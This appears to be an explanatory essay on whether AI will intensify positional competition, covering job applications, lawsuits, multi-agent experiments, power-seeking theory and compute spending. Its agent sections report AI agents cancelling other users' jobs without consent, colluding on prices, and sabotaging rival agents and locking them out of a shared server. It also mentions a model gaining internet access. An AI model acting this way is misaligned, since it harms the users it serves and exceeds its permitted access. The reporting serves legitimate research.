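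Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a good deal of the wealth people have gained since Keynes's time has gone on trying to outdo one another, and that some people probably have unlimited appetites. But he denies that wanting more would keep people in work, because a billionaire who wanted a longer yacht would have AI design and build it. Alfano and Maffettone reach the opposite conclusion by assuming that people would compete over things that require human time. Both could be right about different purchases, since a yacht built by AI would need steel but no workers, while handmade furniture would still need people to make it. Bostrom also allows for exceptions. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), he named priests, prostitutes and politicians as workers whom people might want to be human even if a machine could do everything they do.

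Bostrom also gives competition a positive role. He suggests that people with nothing they need to do could set themselves goals and rules, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with a club. The Economist's discussion of his book similarly distinguishes sport, which people value for itself, from rivalry that Bostrom sees as a failure of coordination and that everyone would be better off without. Interest in chess has grown since a computer beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess players compete for first place using a board and their own time.

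Such games stay cheap only if the rules prevent people from buying an advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* objects that if people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win. Even without robot bodies, parents could pay for the right genes, and sporting talent would become largely a matter of exploiting the definition of an unfair advantage. Motor racing already works partly like this. A society that used games to give people purpose could end up creating new spending contests.

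Advanced AI might make it possible to meet everyone's absolute wants, those they would have regardless of what others own, at negligible cost. Machines could cheaply supply food, clothing, medicine and most of what goes into a house. Wants that depend on something in fixed supply are harder to meet. Everybody needs somewhere to live, and a person with no land and little income could have any number of machine-made goods and still struggle to pay the rent in a popular city. A modest home in a less popular place should remain affordable, since the world has far more habitable land than desirable locations, but people also need to be near their families. Some patients will want a human nurse, whose time is limited.

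The second claim, that people would stop competing once these wants were met, doesn't follow from the first, and Bostrom doesn't make it. Some people would stop. Those who save hard to retire early show that people can decide they have enough, and anybody with a copying machine could do the same. How well this works depends on what others are competing for. Someone with no interest in yachts loses little when billionaires build longer ones, apart from any resources the yachts take from other uses. But someone who drops out of a bidding war for coastal homes has to live elsewhere.

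Population growth could undermine even the first claim. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a response to Bostrom's book, argues that he underplays both rivalry for first place and the wish to control others. It adds that if advanced AI systems could copy themselves and pass on their traits, the lineages that multiplied fastest would come to dominate. Their numbers would grow exponentially, while the energy and matter within reach could grow no faster than the volume a civilisation can explore, so even a machine that made everything free except land and energy could not keep satisfying them. Beings with no wish to reproduce would still have to compete with them for resources. The competition need not be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. A world that agreed to limit copying could avoid it, but the essay suggests that such a world would probably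 be unstable, because a single lineage that broke the agreement would restart the growth.

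## Would AI agents compete for standing, for their owners or for themselves?

AI systems can add to rivalry without multiplying by themselves, as they do in the evolutionary argument against Bostrom's utopia. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. People may use agents to get ahead in existing contests. Agents may also gather resources, and keep them from rivals, because resources help with almost any task. Or training may have given some models a preference for being ahead. Field evidence from job applications and American courts shows people using AI in existing contests. The claim that agents would compete for resources as a means to other goals rests mostly on theory, and the few experiments on whether models prefer being ahead are weak.

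### Job applications that anyone can write

On Freelancer.com, people bid for short jobs such as coding and send a written proposal with each bid. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each proposal fitted the job advertised. Before AI writing tools spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to do the job successfully. After the tools spread, tailoring did far less to help workers get hired, and it stopped predicting success.

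In April 2023 the site gave members on its higher-priced plans a button that wrote tailored cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 5 million letters from the months before and after. The tool improved tailoring most for workers who had written generic letters before. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 per cent, while the correlation between hearing back and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent. Access to the tool may have raised a worker's chance of a reply by about 5 per cent, but that estimate was not robust. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages.

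The number of jobs stayed the same, but different workers may have won them. Galdin and Silbert used data from before the AI tools to simulate a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from proposals. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, because abler workers tend to charge more and could no longer show their ability. The simulation is harsher than reality, since its employers can't find a new way to test people. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that real employers might hold live interviews or hire someone to do the first tenth of a job as a trial. Both methods take more time than reading a proposal.

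*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations, because the improvements came in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. A good letter is a positional good in Brighouse and Swift's sense, and it loses most of its value when everyone has one. Applicants then compete on things AI cannot yet easily supply, such as a record of finished jobs.

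It is harder to say whether total effort rose. Most people on Freelancer.com sent AI letters with little or no editing, so they spent less time on each. The site also limits how many bids a worker can make, from 6 a month for free members to 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the AI tool. Without a limit, workers can send many more letters because each takes less time. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report that applications on LinkedIn rose 45 per cent in a year, an increase widely attributed to AI.

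### More lawsuits, much the same results

American federal courts can't cap the number of applicants as Freelancer.com does. Anyone may sue there without a lawyer, and for two decades people who did so brought about 11 per cent of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that this share averaged 16.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and had reached 22.3 per cent by late 2025. These plaintiffs filed 55 per cent more cases per quarter than before the release, while filings by lawyers fell slightly.

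Cohen-Sasson then looked for complaints whose style resembled AI writing. These cited more law than other recent complaints, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4, but they were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61 per cent of them compared with 54 per cent of the others. Style is an imperfect guide to who used AI, and many of the newest cases are still open. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the surge. However, Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found the increase concentrated in cases that mainly require a well-organised account of events, such as consumer credit disputes, with almost no increase in patent and securities cases.

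Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, which are the motions, replies and orders that make up a case's record. By mid-2025, cases with a self-represented party were producing 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The cases did not end sooner, and the mix of outcomes changed little. Lawyers are writing more too, with 23 per cent more entries per case, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, describes self-represented plaintiffs as a costly new opponent for large law firms.

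This comes closest to a contest in which easier effort raises total effort without changing who wins. Yet much of the extra effort comes from people who might not have been able to sue before, and Cohen-Sasson points out that if the win rate holds steady as cases increase, more people win. The contest mostly uses up judges' time, which nobody can expand quickly because only Congress can create more of these judgeships, so the courts get crowded in the way Hirsch described for suburbs.

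Advertising seems more likely to be pure escalation, since one brand's campaign partly cancels another's, but there is little field evidence yet of how AI has affected it.

### When everyone has their own agent

People still decide whether to apply for a job or file a lawsuit, but as they delegate more, their agents will increasingly deal with one another directly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everybody. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for something limited: a computing budget, a queue for adding code before a deadline, a clinic's full calendar, or a shared order or booking.

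In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers together wanted more than the budget allowed. In one, they wanted 288 million tokens, the units of text an AI model processes, from a budget of 100 million. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message one another and 7 per cent if they couldn't. In the shared orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

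Most of this loss did not come from agents fighting over the budget. When the group grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the clinic, Claude agents often offered an urgent patient a later appointment or some other alternative instead of moving a routine appointment. GPT and Qwen agents behaved more like rivals. They cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually got more valuable work done than runs without it. With four or eight users, adding a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first was enough for the group to beat the single agent.

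Because Paliskara and colleagues fixed the budgets, their results don't show whether competing agents would press for bigger ones. Another experiment shows how fast requests can grow. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,000 requests for each accepted job.

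Anthropic attributes failures like this to the tendency of copies of one model to do the same thing in the same situation. This uniformity can also leave capacity idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete and usually left some undone. Putting a different number in each agent's prompt raised the average from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number helped much less, or made things worse. A decent queueing system would probably prevent both flooding and idleness, and neither is much evidence of how many resources agents would seek if they could coordinate.

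Agents working for rival firms may even compete too little. Anthropic ran a pricing game among three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Such agreements hurt customers, but agents that can agree on prices might also agree to spend less on advertising, which would save resources.

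### Resources as a means to other goals

An agent might compete with others even if nobody told it to beat them. Money, electricity and computing power help with nearly any task, and the agent can't use what a rival already holds. AI safety researchers call acquiring such resources a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve a wide range of final goals.

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, puts the rivalry into mathematics. A player's power is how well it could do, averaged over the goals it might have, if it made the best possible reply to what everyone else is doing:

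*Pᵢ* = E[max *uᵢ*(*a*, *s*)],

where *uᵢ* is the reward player *i* expects from its action *a*, *s* is what the other players are doing, the maximum is over the player's possible actions, and E is the average over its possible goals. Take chess, and score a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Between two beginners, either could win by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes, so each has a power of 1 and the total is 2. Between players who both already make their best replies, the total is 0.

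Stavrianos proves that if the players' rewards always add up to a constant *c*, their powers add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only when everyone is already making a best reply. This follows because a best reply earns a player at least as much as its current play does, and everyone's current play earns *c* in total. As agents get better at the game, they stop leaving mistakes for others to exploit. After that, one agent can gain power only if another loses it, whatever they are trying to achieve.

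One commenter thought this merely formalised the obvious fact that better play in such games leaves opponents less room. A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes complete conflict, while real agents often have compatible goals. Stavrianos suspects that if all players wanted the same thing, they could all have maximum power at once.

An agent might want more resources than its rivals because they help it do its task, or because it values rank for its own sake. The difference matters most when resources are plentiful. Suppose two agents share 100 chips and each needs 40 for its task. An agent that cares only about its task takes 40 and has no reason to mind what happens to the rest. One that cares about rank would want more than its rival has, and would give something up to get it. If each task needed 70 chips, both kinds of agent would take as many as they could, and an observer couldn't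 tell them apart. Abundance therefore ends competition between agents that care only about their tasks, as long as those tasks can be finished. Some can't, such as finding ever larger prime numbers, and an agent working on one of those could use more computing power indefinitely without caring who was ahead.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random and describes each of its options by the prospects it leaves open, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one option leaves open every prospect that another does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the possibilities in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power roughly would, the agent is practically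 certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. The proof doesn't establish how much risk, and the amount could be tiny.

Few real choices are that simple, because gaining one thing usually means giving up another. An agent that seized a rival's chips might lose its owner's trust. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful across goals can rank every pair of options, so in many situations we can't predict what an agent will do from the usefulness of power alone. He thinks such predictions work better for agents with a good chance of near-total power.

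Tarsney also discusses two philosophers who are more sceptical. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are useful for most purposes but doesn't count power-seeking among them, and he warns that defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends makes the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. David Thorstad argues that the existing power-seeking theorems do not prove what their proponents claim, especially about catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that those theorems rest on narrow assumptions. Both critics claim only that the arguments so far haven't shown that agents will seek power.

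In the experiment that comes closest to observing this kind of rivalry, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling it about the others. Every model tested sabotaged its competitors' work, and in many runs one agent locked the others out. Nobody had asked the agents to outrank each other, but controlling the server was a way to finish the task. The newer models usually settled the conflict. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with the older Claude Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or was never resolved. Truces often followed once the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. This suggests that they were fighting over the means to finish their tasks, since agents intent on winning would have had less reason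 to stop.

### Do models mind being second?

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether models care about being ahead. Eight models chose among four ways of giving points to themselves and another model. After choosing, each model was told that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and could change its answer. It was then told what its opponent had supposedly picked and could change again. The study ran 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables, one for each combination of 56 pairings, four messages about the score and four opposing moves.

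They present the "decreasing gap" table, in which gaining points shrinks the lead, as the crucial one. The published numbers in that table only partly fit this description, and the "increasing gap" table fits it better.

| Option | Decreasing gap: own points, other's points (lead) | Increasing gap: own points, other's points (lead) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 9 (−4) | 5, 7 (−2) |
| B | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
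| C | 1, −2 (+3) | 2, −2 (+4) |
| D | −3, −4 (+1) | −1, −6 (+5) |

In the decreasing-gap table, a model that cared only about its own points would choose A. A model would choose B instead if it valued each point of lead at more than a seventh of a point of its own. C gives the model three fewer points than B and no more lead, so it makes sense only for a model that wants the other player to do badly. In the increasing-gap table, each step from A to D reduces the model's own points and widens its lead.

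Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that models did most to hold down their opponents' scores in the decreasing-gap table, and that each model's style was much the same in all three tables. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick grew more aggressive when behind. In the increasing-gap table it eventually chose D, losing a point so that its rival would lose six. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted their choices to the score. Mistral Small chose what it described as the fairest option, and Grok 3 mini pursued its own points without trying to hurt its opponent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 followed what the researchers call a rigid ethical line, picking B throughout the other two tables. But in a published reply whose numbers match the decreasing-gap table, a DeepSeek model picked D because its opponent had, which fits that label badly.

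B is therefore hard to interpret, because a model might choose it for fairness, on principle or to get ahead. The prompts also described a 100-point evaluation and told models whether they were winning. A model could reasonably take such instructions to mean that it should try to finish ahead, just as a person can play to win at cards without caring about rank in the rest of life. The pattern changed in an imaginary workplace, which suggests that the models had no stable preference for being ahead. There, Llama 4 Maverick was the most collaborative, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini had high scores for envy.

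All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The closest studies from 2026 measure selfishness rather than rivalry. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents making joint decisions gave less weight to their partner's preferences than people do, and were more likely to compromise when doing so raised their own reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models playing economic games earned more for themselves than their stated preferences predicted, and that their choices implied almost no altruism. Such an agent would pick A in either table, taking five points however many its opponent got. Researchers would need to offer current models choices like these, without announcing a contest, to find out whether rank affects what they choose.

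Agents could add greatly to rivalry even if no model cares about its rank, because their owners care about theirs. So far the extra effort in hiring and litigation has mainly used up the time of recruiters and judges. If employers and courts start using AI to read what AI writes, that time will limit competition less, and competition will use more computing power. An agent gives up no free time to compete, so it can keep drafting motions as long as its owner thinks another one is worth paying for the computing.

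## Is the demand for computing power driven by rivalry?

AI agents need chips and electricity, and technology companies are installing both so fast that many people call it an arms race. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending on buildings and equipment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Not all of this went on AI, since about a third of Amazon's share fell outside its cloud business. Companies would also spend heavily without rivalry if customers wanted a lot of AI, or if AI had become cheap enough for jobs that nobody used to bother with. In late 2026, demand from paying customers accounts for a large part of the spending. Rivalry is clearest in the race to train better models and in how early companies reserve capacity.

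### Telling rivalry from ordinary demand

A hospital that pays for AI to read scans wants the readings whether or not other hospitals have them. Its demand stops when it runs out of scans. If each scan takes half as much computing, the hospital buys half as much.

People can also find new uses for output when it becomes cheaper. The British economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because engines became profitable to run where they had been too expensive before. The Jevons effect occurs only if demand grows enough to outweigh the gain in efficiency. Suppose better software halves the computing that an AI task takes, and the price of a task halves with it. Total computing rises by half if users ask for three times as many tasks, but falls by a quarter if they ask for only one and a half times as many.

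A company may also need more computing power than its rivals. If a slightly better model wins most customers, and more computing power makes a model better, then how much a company needs depends on how much its rivals have.

To tell whether rivalry drives a company's demand for computing power, it is more useful to look at how the company responds when its rivals change and its customers do not than at how it responds to falling costs. When chips improve, rivals in a contest spend the same money and get more computing done, as bitcoin miners do, but ordinary users would do the same if their demand grew in step with the fall in cost.

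| What changes | Users value the output for itself | Cheaper output finds new uses | Companies need more than their rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI task takes half as much computing | Companies buy less computing power | They buy more | They buy about as much, and get twice the work from it |
| A rival doubles its capacity, but customers want no more than before | No reason to expand | No reason to expand | They expand to keep up, unless the rival is out of reach |
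| All companies halve their capacity | Customers lose services they value | Customers lose the least valuable uses first | Companies keep their places and save money |

The exception for a rival out of reach comes from the lottery-style contest. When the prize is worth 100, the best reply to a rival who spends 9 is to spend 21, and the best reply to one who spends 16 is to spend 24. But the best reply drops back to 21 against a rival who spends 49, and to nothing against one who spends 100. A company far enough ahead can therefore discourage the others from spending.

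Two things make these predictions less clear-cut. Sellers of any product earn more when they all cut output and prices rise, so competitors can want to slow down together for ordinary commercial reasons. The race is also largely for customers' money, so there would be much less to race for if nobody would pay for AI.

### How much customers are paying for

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at Google Cloud more than doubled and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48 per cent, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. In September OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of its Astra model was straining its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui,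 2026).

Cloud revenue is imperfect evidence, however, because some customers are AI developers who rent chips to compete with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests a limit on how much of the demand for computing power the race between leading developers could explain. It estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably brings the total to less than half. So even if rivalry explained every chip those five used, more than half of the world's AI chips were probably used for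 other things. They were used to run smaller developers' models and freely available ones, generate images and speech, and choose which posts and advertisements people saw.

Some of that other work is competitive too. Because people's time is limited, a feed that keeps them scrolling for longer takes time from other apps. On the other hand, the developers use many of their chips to answer customers' requests, which reduces the share of demand for computing power that the race to build better models could explain.

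AI developers' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. If the two companies began with a fifth of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Their revenue could justify much of this growth. Anthropic's annualised sales rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

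### Buying before the customers arrive

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how far ahead a developer will commit itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that in early November 2026 the company disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, compared with $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter. That total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments for computing. A week later the figure was $900.9 billion, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes as capacity the company has secured before demand is clear.

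The schedule makes these sums less alarming. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It expects to have incurred $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by a little over half to cover that average alone. It grew by about 47 per cent in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company could also avoid paying some of the original total, since $213.8 billion of it was conditional or came with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, reported purchase commitments of $924 billion, but it is a far larger business.

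Companies would have reason to order early even without rivalry, because chips and power take years to arrive. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* reports that the largest companies order Nvidia's chips years ahead, so a company that expects many customers in 2029 must order before they sign up. Rivalry adds a second reason, because whoever reserves capacity first leaves less for the others, and a company that waits for proof of demand may find nothing left to buy. Readers can't tell from the filings which reason weighed more.

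Executives have said fairly openly that they would rather spend too much than too little. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. But he added that Google could find other uses for any surplus capacity, an argument that a company without rivals could also make. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closer to describing a contest in September 2025, when he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was being too slow and missing out on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In October 2026 Andy Jassy of Amazon mainly cited customers, predicting that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in each of the next two years. He agreed that spreading the investment over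 25 years might be more convenient, but said the opportunity did not allow it. Executives also make such remarks to reassure shareholders, so the remarks are weaker evidence than what the companies do.

Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by demand from current customers. It expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, yet it has no cloud business to rent out the capacity, as Google and Amazon do. Epoch AI describes it as spending heavily to catch up. Meta told investors that its Muse models take a lot of computing to run and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse would then become profitable once its sales had grown. If each request needs a tenth of the chips, Meta will fill the same capacity only when people make ten times as many requests, so the plan relies on a large Jevons effect as well as on overtaking rivals.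 Some of the spending supports a business that is already profitable. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025 went on recommending content and advertisements.

Google has a search business to defend. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 per cent in the third, and investors worry that people will ask AI chatbots instead. If Google builds AI services to keep its existing search users, much of the revenue it protects is money it was already earning. Spending for that purpose resembles a contest, even though customers pay for the resulting services.

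Shareholders can limit such spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 per cent in a year to about $62 billion. Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results, and Amazon's fell by roughly 7 per cent. Both companies had also missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings, so investors were not reacting only to spending on data centres.

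### Would they slow down if the others did?

A company in a contest should want everyone to do less but be reluctant to do less alone. The leading developers' statements in autumn 2026 fit this fairly well. Condon reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and for government measures that change their incentives.

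Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI carries out and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic said it would expect these numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, which implies that rivals affect how it works today. Coordination would not necessarily lead Anthropic to buy fewer chips, though, since it could move them from training to safety research or to customers.

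Both companies gave danger rather than cost as their reason for slowing down. They are still rivals, because each fears that the others would use the time to get ahead. Their competition does give customers better models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

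OpenAI has nevertheless paused work on its own, which suggests it did not believe that losing two weeks would lose it the race. Over the summer of 2026 it suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and says that the largest planned training run was still on hold in August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and kept the pause until 1 October. In late September it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays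 latest model over security concerns*.

The pauses are weaker evidence about demand for chips. They were short, and they followed embarrassing incidents that led lawmakers to press for action. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going during the summer slowdown, and none of the pauses led it to cancel orders for future capacity. Some of the new safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Data centres could therefore stay nearly as busy even if the race slowed.

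### When better algorithms win

If having the best ideas matters more than having the biggest data centres, rivalry should push developers to hire researchers more than to buy chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives this view some support by crediting algorithms with most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most advanced of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

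That is a small part of what Anthropic's chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the company probably had the computing power of more than a million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. An H100 can carry out at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a million of them ran at a third of that speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days. Nearly all of the chips' time over the year must therefore go to serving customers and running experiments, rather than to the final training of a model.

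Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which is why Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with twice the chips can test twice as many ideas at once. Rivalry may therefore increase the number of experiments rather than the size of any one training run. As with the bitcoin miners' more efficient chips, the resulting improvements give a developer no reason to stop experimenting if its rivals are improving too.

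### Prices first, chips later

The chips companies can install this month were ordered a year or two ago. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., which makes most advanced chips, has "almost a monopoly", Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University told Axios. Energy and water constraints also delay new data centres. So in the short run, rivalry mostly affects who gets the existing chips and how much they pay.

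Suppose the world has 10 million chips for rent and buyers are willing to spend $100 billion a year on them. The rent settles at $10,000 per chip. If rivalry leads buyers to offer another $30 billion, the rent rises to $13,000, but there are still 10 million chips, so the extra $30 billion all goes to the owners as scarcity rent. Now suppose that suppliers can add chips at a yearly cost of $11,000 each, including the building and the power. They had no reason to add any at the old rent, but at $13,000 they build until the rent falls to $11,000. Buyers then rent about 11.8 million chips for their $130 billion. The added demand, which at first only transferred money to owners, has led to 1.8 million extra chips that use electricity and materials.

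Something like the first stage happened in 2026. The hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent early in the year, which Epoch AI thinks was most likely because of buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune, Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but a loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because capacity it expected from other companies arrived late, so it was willing to pay for more than suppliers could deliver.

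Chip rents would also rise if customers suddenly wanted more AI, so the increase is not evidence of rivalry in particular. It doesn't rule out the Jevons effect either, even though that effect depends on falling costs. If software let each chip do four times as many tasks while its rent rose by 30 per cent, the chip cost of a task would still fall by about two-thirds.

During the shortage, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. If xAI had cared only about staying ahead of Anthropic, it would have kept those chips out of Anthropic's hands. It may have decided that the rent was worth more than its competitive position, or that the leaders were too far ahead to be worth chasing with those chips. But xAI was still competing, since it was also planning a large expansion of the second site.

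Electricity use indicates how large the later stage could be. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. AI would therefore add nearly 390 terawatt-hours of annual demand, about twice what bitcoin mining uses now, though this includes growth from every motive, not only rivalry. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the projection, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, shortages of grid connections, memory and power equipment limit the growth. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed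 what their grids can support, and companies will not build all of them.

Local opposition also limits the building of data centres. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complain about higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Such votes don't reduce companies' incentive to compete. If enough towns refuse, companies will have to build in less convenient places or bid more for existing capacity, and rivalry will go on raising rents for longer before it adds many chips.

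## Does abundance make conflict over computing power less likely?

Governments also compete for computing power, and unlike companies, they can use force. Optimists think AI will make them less inclined to do so, because countries that are about to become enormously richer have little reason to risk a war over who gets more. This argument is persuasive for countries that care only about how much they have, but much weaker for those that care about their share. It can also fail for any country if AI shifts military power faster than rivals can make deals.

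### Sharing a thousand times more

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the optimistic case in AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He starts with two parties dividing a fixed quantity of resources, so one's gain is the other's loss. If AI increases the total by half, each party still has a strong reason to seek 90 per cent instead of 50. If AI increases it a thousandfold, half is already a vast improvement on the present. The extra 40 per cent adds comparatively little, and trying to seize it invites resistance and perhaps war.

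In a simple example, two countries each have half a unit of resources, and the total is about to grow. Each can share the new total equally or try to take 90 per cent of it. A country that tries and fails keeps only its current half unit. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which the attempt beats sharing.

| What the country values | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
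|---|---|---|
| Its own resources, with each doubling worth the same | 41 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Its share of the total | 29 per cent | 56 per cent |

As the total grows further, the threshold in the top row approaches 100 per cent, so only a country almost sure of winning would take the risk. The threshold in the bottom row never rises above 56 per cent, so a country that values its share would fight for 90 per cent of the total at slightly better than even odds, however rich both sides could become.

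Drexler thinks even the assumption behind the top row overstates the appeal of extra wealth. It implies that someone would be as keen to double an income of $100 million as one of $100,000, which is untrue of most people. But he adds that his argument depends on leaders facing one big decision. A thousandfold increase is the same as about seventeen successive increases of 50 per cent. If countries faced these one at a time, and lost only that round's gain when a grab failed, the threshold would be 41 per cent in every round.

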